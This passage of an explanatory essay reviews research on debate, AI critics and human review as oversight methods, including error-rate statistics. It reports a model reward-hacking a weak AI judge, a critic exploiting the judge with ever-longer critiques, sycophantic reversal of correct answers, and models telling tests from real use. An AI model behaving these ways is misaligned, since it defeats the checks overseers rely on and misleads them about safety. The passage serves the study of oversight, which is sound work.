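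Two recent experiments found that debate made human judges more accurate, while consultancy did not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked non-experts about unfamiliar technologies such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

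The gain in the second experiment is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate, so their true accuracy afterwards could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. They also happened to start below 50%, which left more room to improve. If debate were no better than consultancy, a gap in final accuracy this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

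Carro and colleagues got better results by combining several people's answers. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Individual judges were also right more often when they were confident. Of the judges who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. An organisation could accept confident verdicts and investigate the rest, but only 28% of the verdicts were that confident, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

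Elasky and colleagues studied when an AI critic helps an AI judge, using programming and logic problems with known answers. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting them, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, so long exchanges may not be worth a reviewer's time.

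Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges was human. But the second requirement probably applies to people as well. If a critic tells a programmer which input makes a program fail, the programmer can check by running the program on that input. But an objection to a forecast or a safety argument may be as hard to assess as the original claim.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps when a generator learns what its judge will accept, a problem the medical evidence leaves out. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not fall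 after its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of what the weak judge had cost:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. In early experiments, it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this, but could prevent a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the right answers, so a developer who uses debate on questions nobody can answer might miss it.

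The kind of help reviewers get also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. AI-written explanations made them faster but also more willing to accept wrong answers. Relevant passages from the document also made them faster, with a better balance between speed and accuracy. Passages give reviewers something to check the answer against, while explanations, like the AI's arguments in the story experiment, give them a reason to agree. For complicated questions, people may do better with the whole document.

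### When the helper makes the same mistakes

Like a second radiologist, an AI helper is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. In the capacity example, reviewers with 60% sensitivity let 40 of the 100 harmful items through. Suppose a helper misses 20 of the 100, and the reviewers act on every correct warning. If the helper's misses are unrelated to the reviewers', 8 harmful items get through. If all 20 of its misses are among the 40 the reviewers miss, 20 get through. The helper has 80% sensitivity in both cases, so testing it alone wouldn't show the difference.

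If developers train both the generator and the helper on human approval, the helper is more likely to miss the generator's mistakes. The generator's remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that raters overlook, and the helper may have learned to overlook them too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that models that share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data or a training process may make similar errors.

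Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges, who discussed a debate in panels of seven, give some support to this worry. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in a minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion made the panel more accurate. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

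A critic can be useful even when it shares weights with the solver. Kenton and colleagues used one model in both roles, and the critic still helped, probably because the roles had opposite incentives and a mistake in mathematics is often easy to check once someone points it out. Both roles are more likely to fail when they lack the same information, such as a patient's history or the rest of a program. A laboratory test or a search of the original records is more likely to reveal the resulting error than another model reading the same summary.

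Questioning the AI that generated a proposal is an even less independent check. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models tended to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A reviewer who challenges a correct answer may therefore lead the AI to withdraw it, and then take the AI's agreement as confirmation that the answer was wrong.

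### When the earlier findings carry over

The evidence from drug screening and radiology is most relevant where someone can eventually find out whether the reviewer was right. Chemists can test a molecule, and doctors can follow a patient for three years. Without such checks, nobody can measure the reviewers' sensitivity or notice if it falls.

Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a case where people can't check their judgments against a known answer. Some developers hope to use AI agents for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, with people approving the results. The research would have to show that the next, more powerful model is safe. Researchers can't test this directly, because that would mean giving the model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on weaker models.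 People would have to judge how much that evidence proves, and their mistakes might go undetected even if no AI was trying to deceive them.

The findings also apply better where people can reverse an error. Wrongly accepting a molecule wastes a test, and developers can undo many bad code changes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has often recovered from poor collective judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if people wrongly approve a dangerous AI system, it could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

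Several approvals are worth more than one only if the checks are independent. Suppose three studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. A person who reads three well-written reports by copies of one AI may have no way to tell which figure is closer to the real chance of error.

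An organisation needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong about the system they are reviewing now. Radiologists' results with one program don't predict their results with another, and further training can change the kinds of mistakes an AI makes. Planting errors can help measure how often reviewers are wrong, but only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an error rate from a test may not hold after release.

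It takes a lot of evidence to show that an error rate is low. If an independent check of n randomly chosen approved items finds no harmful ones, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one approved item in 1,000 is harmful, an organisation would have to check about 3,000 and find no harmful ones. If the check is a second human review at five minutes per item, it takes 250 hours, and it isn't independent if the second reviewers overlook the same things as the first.
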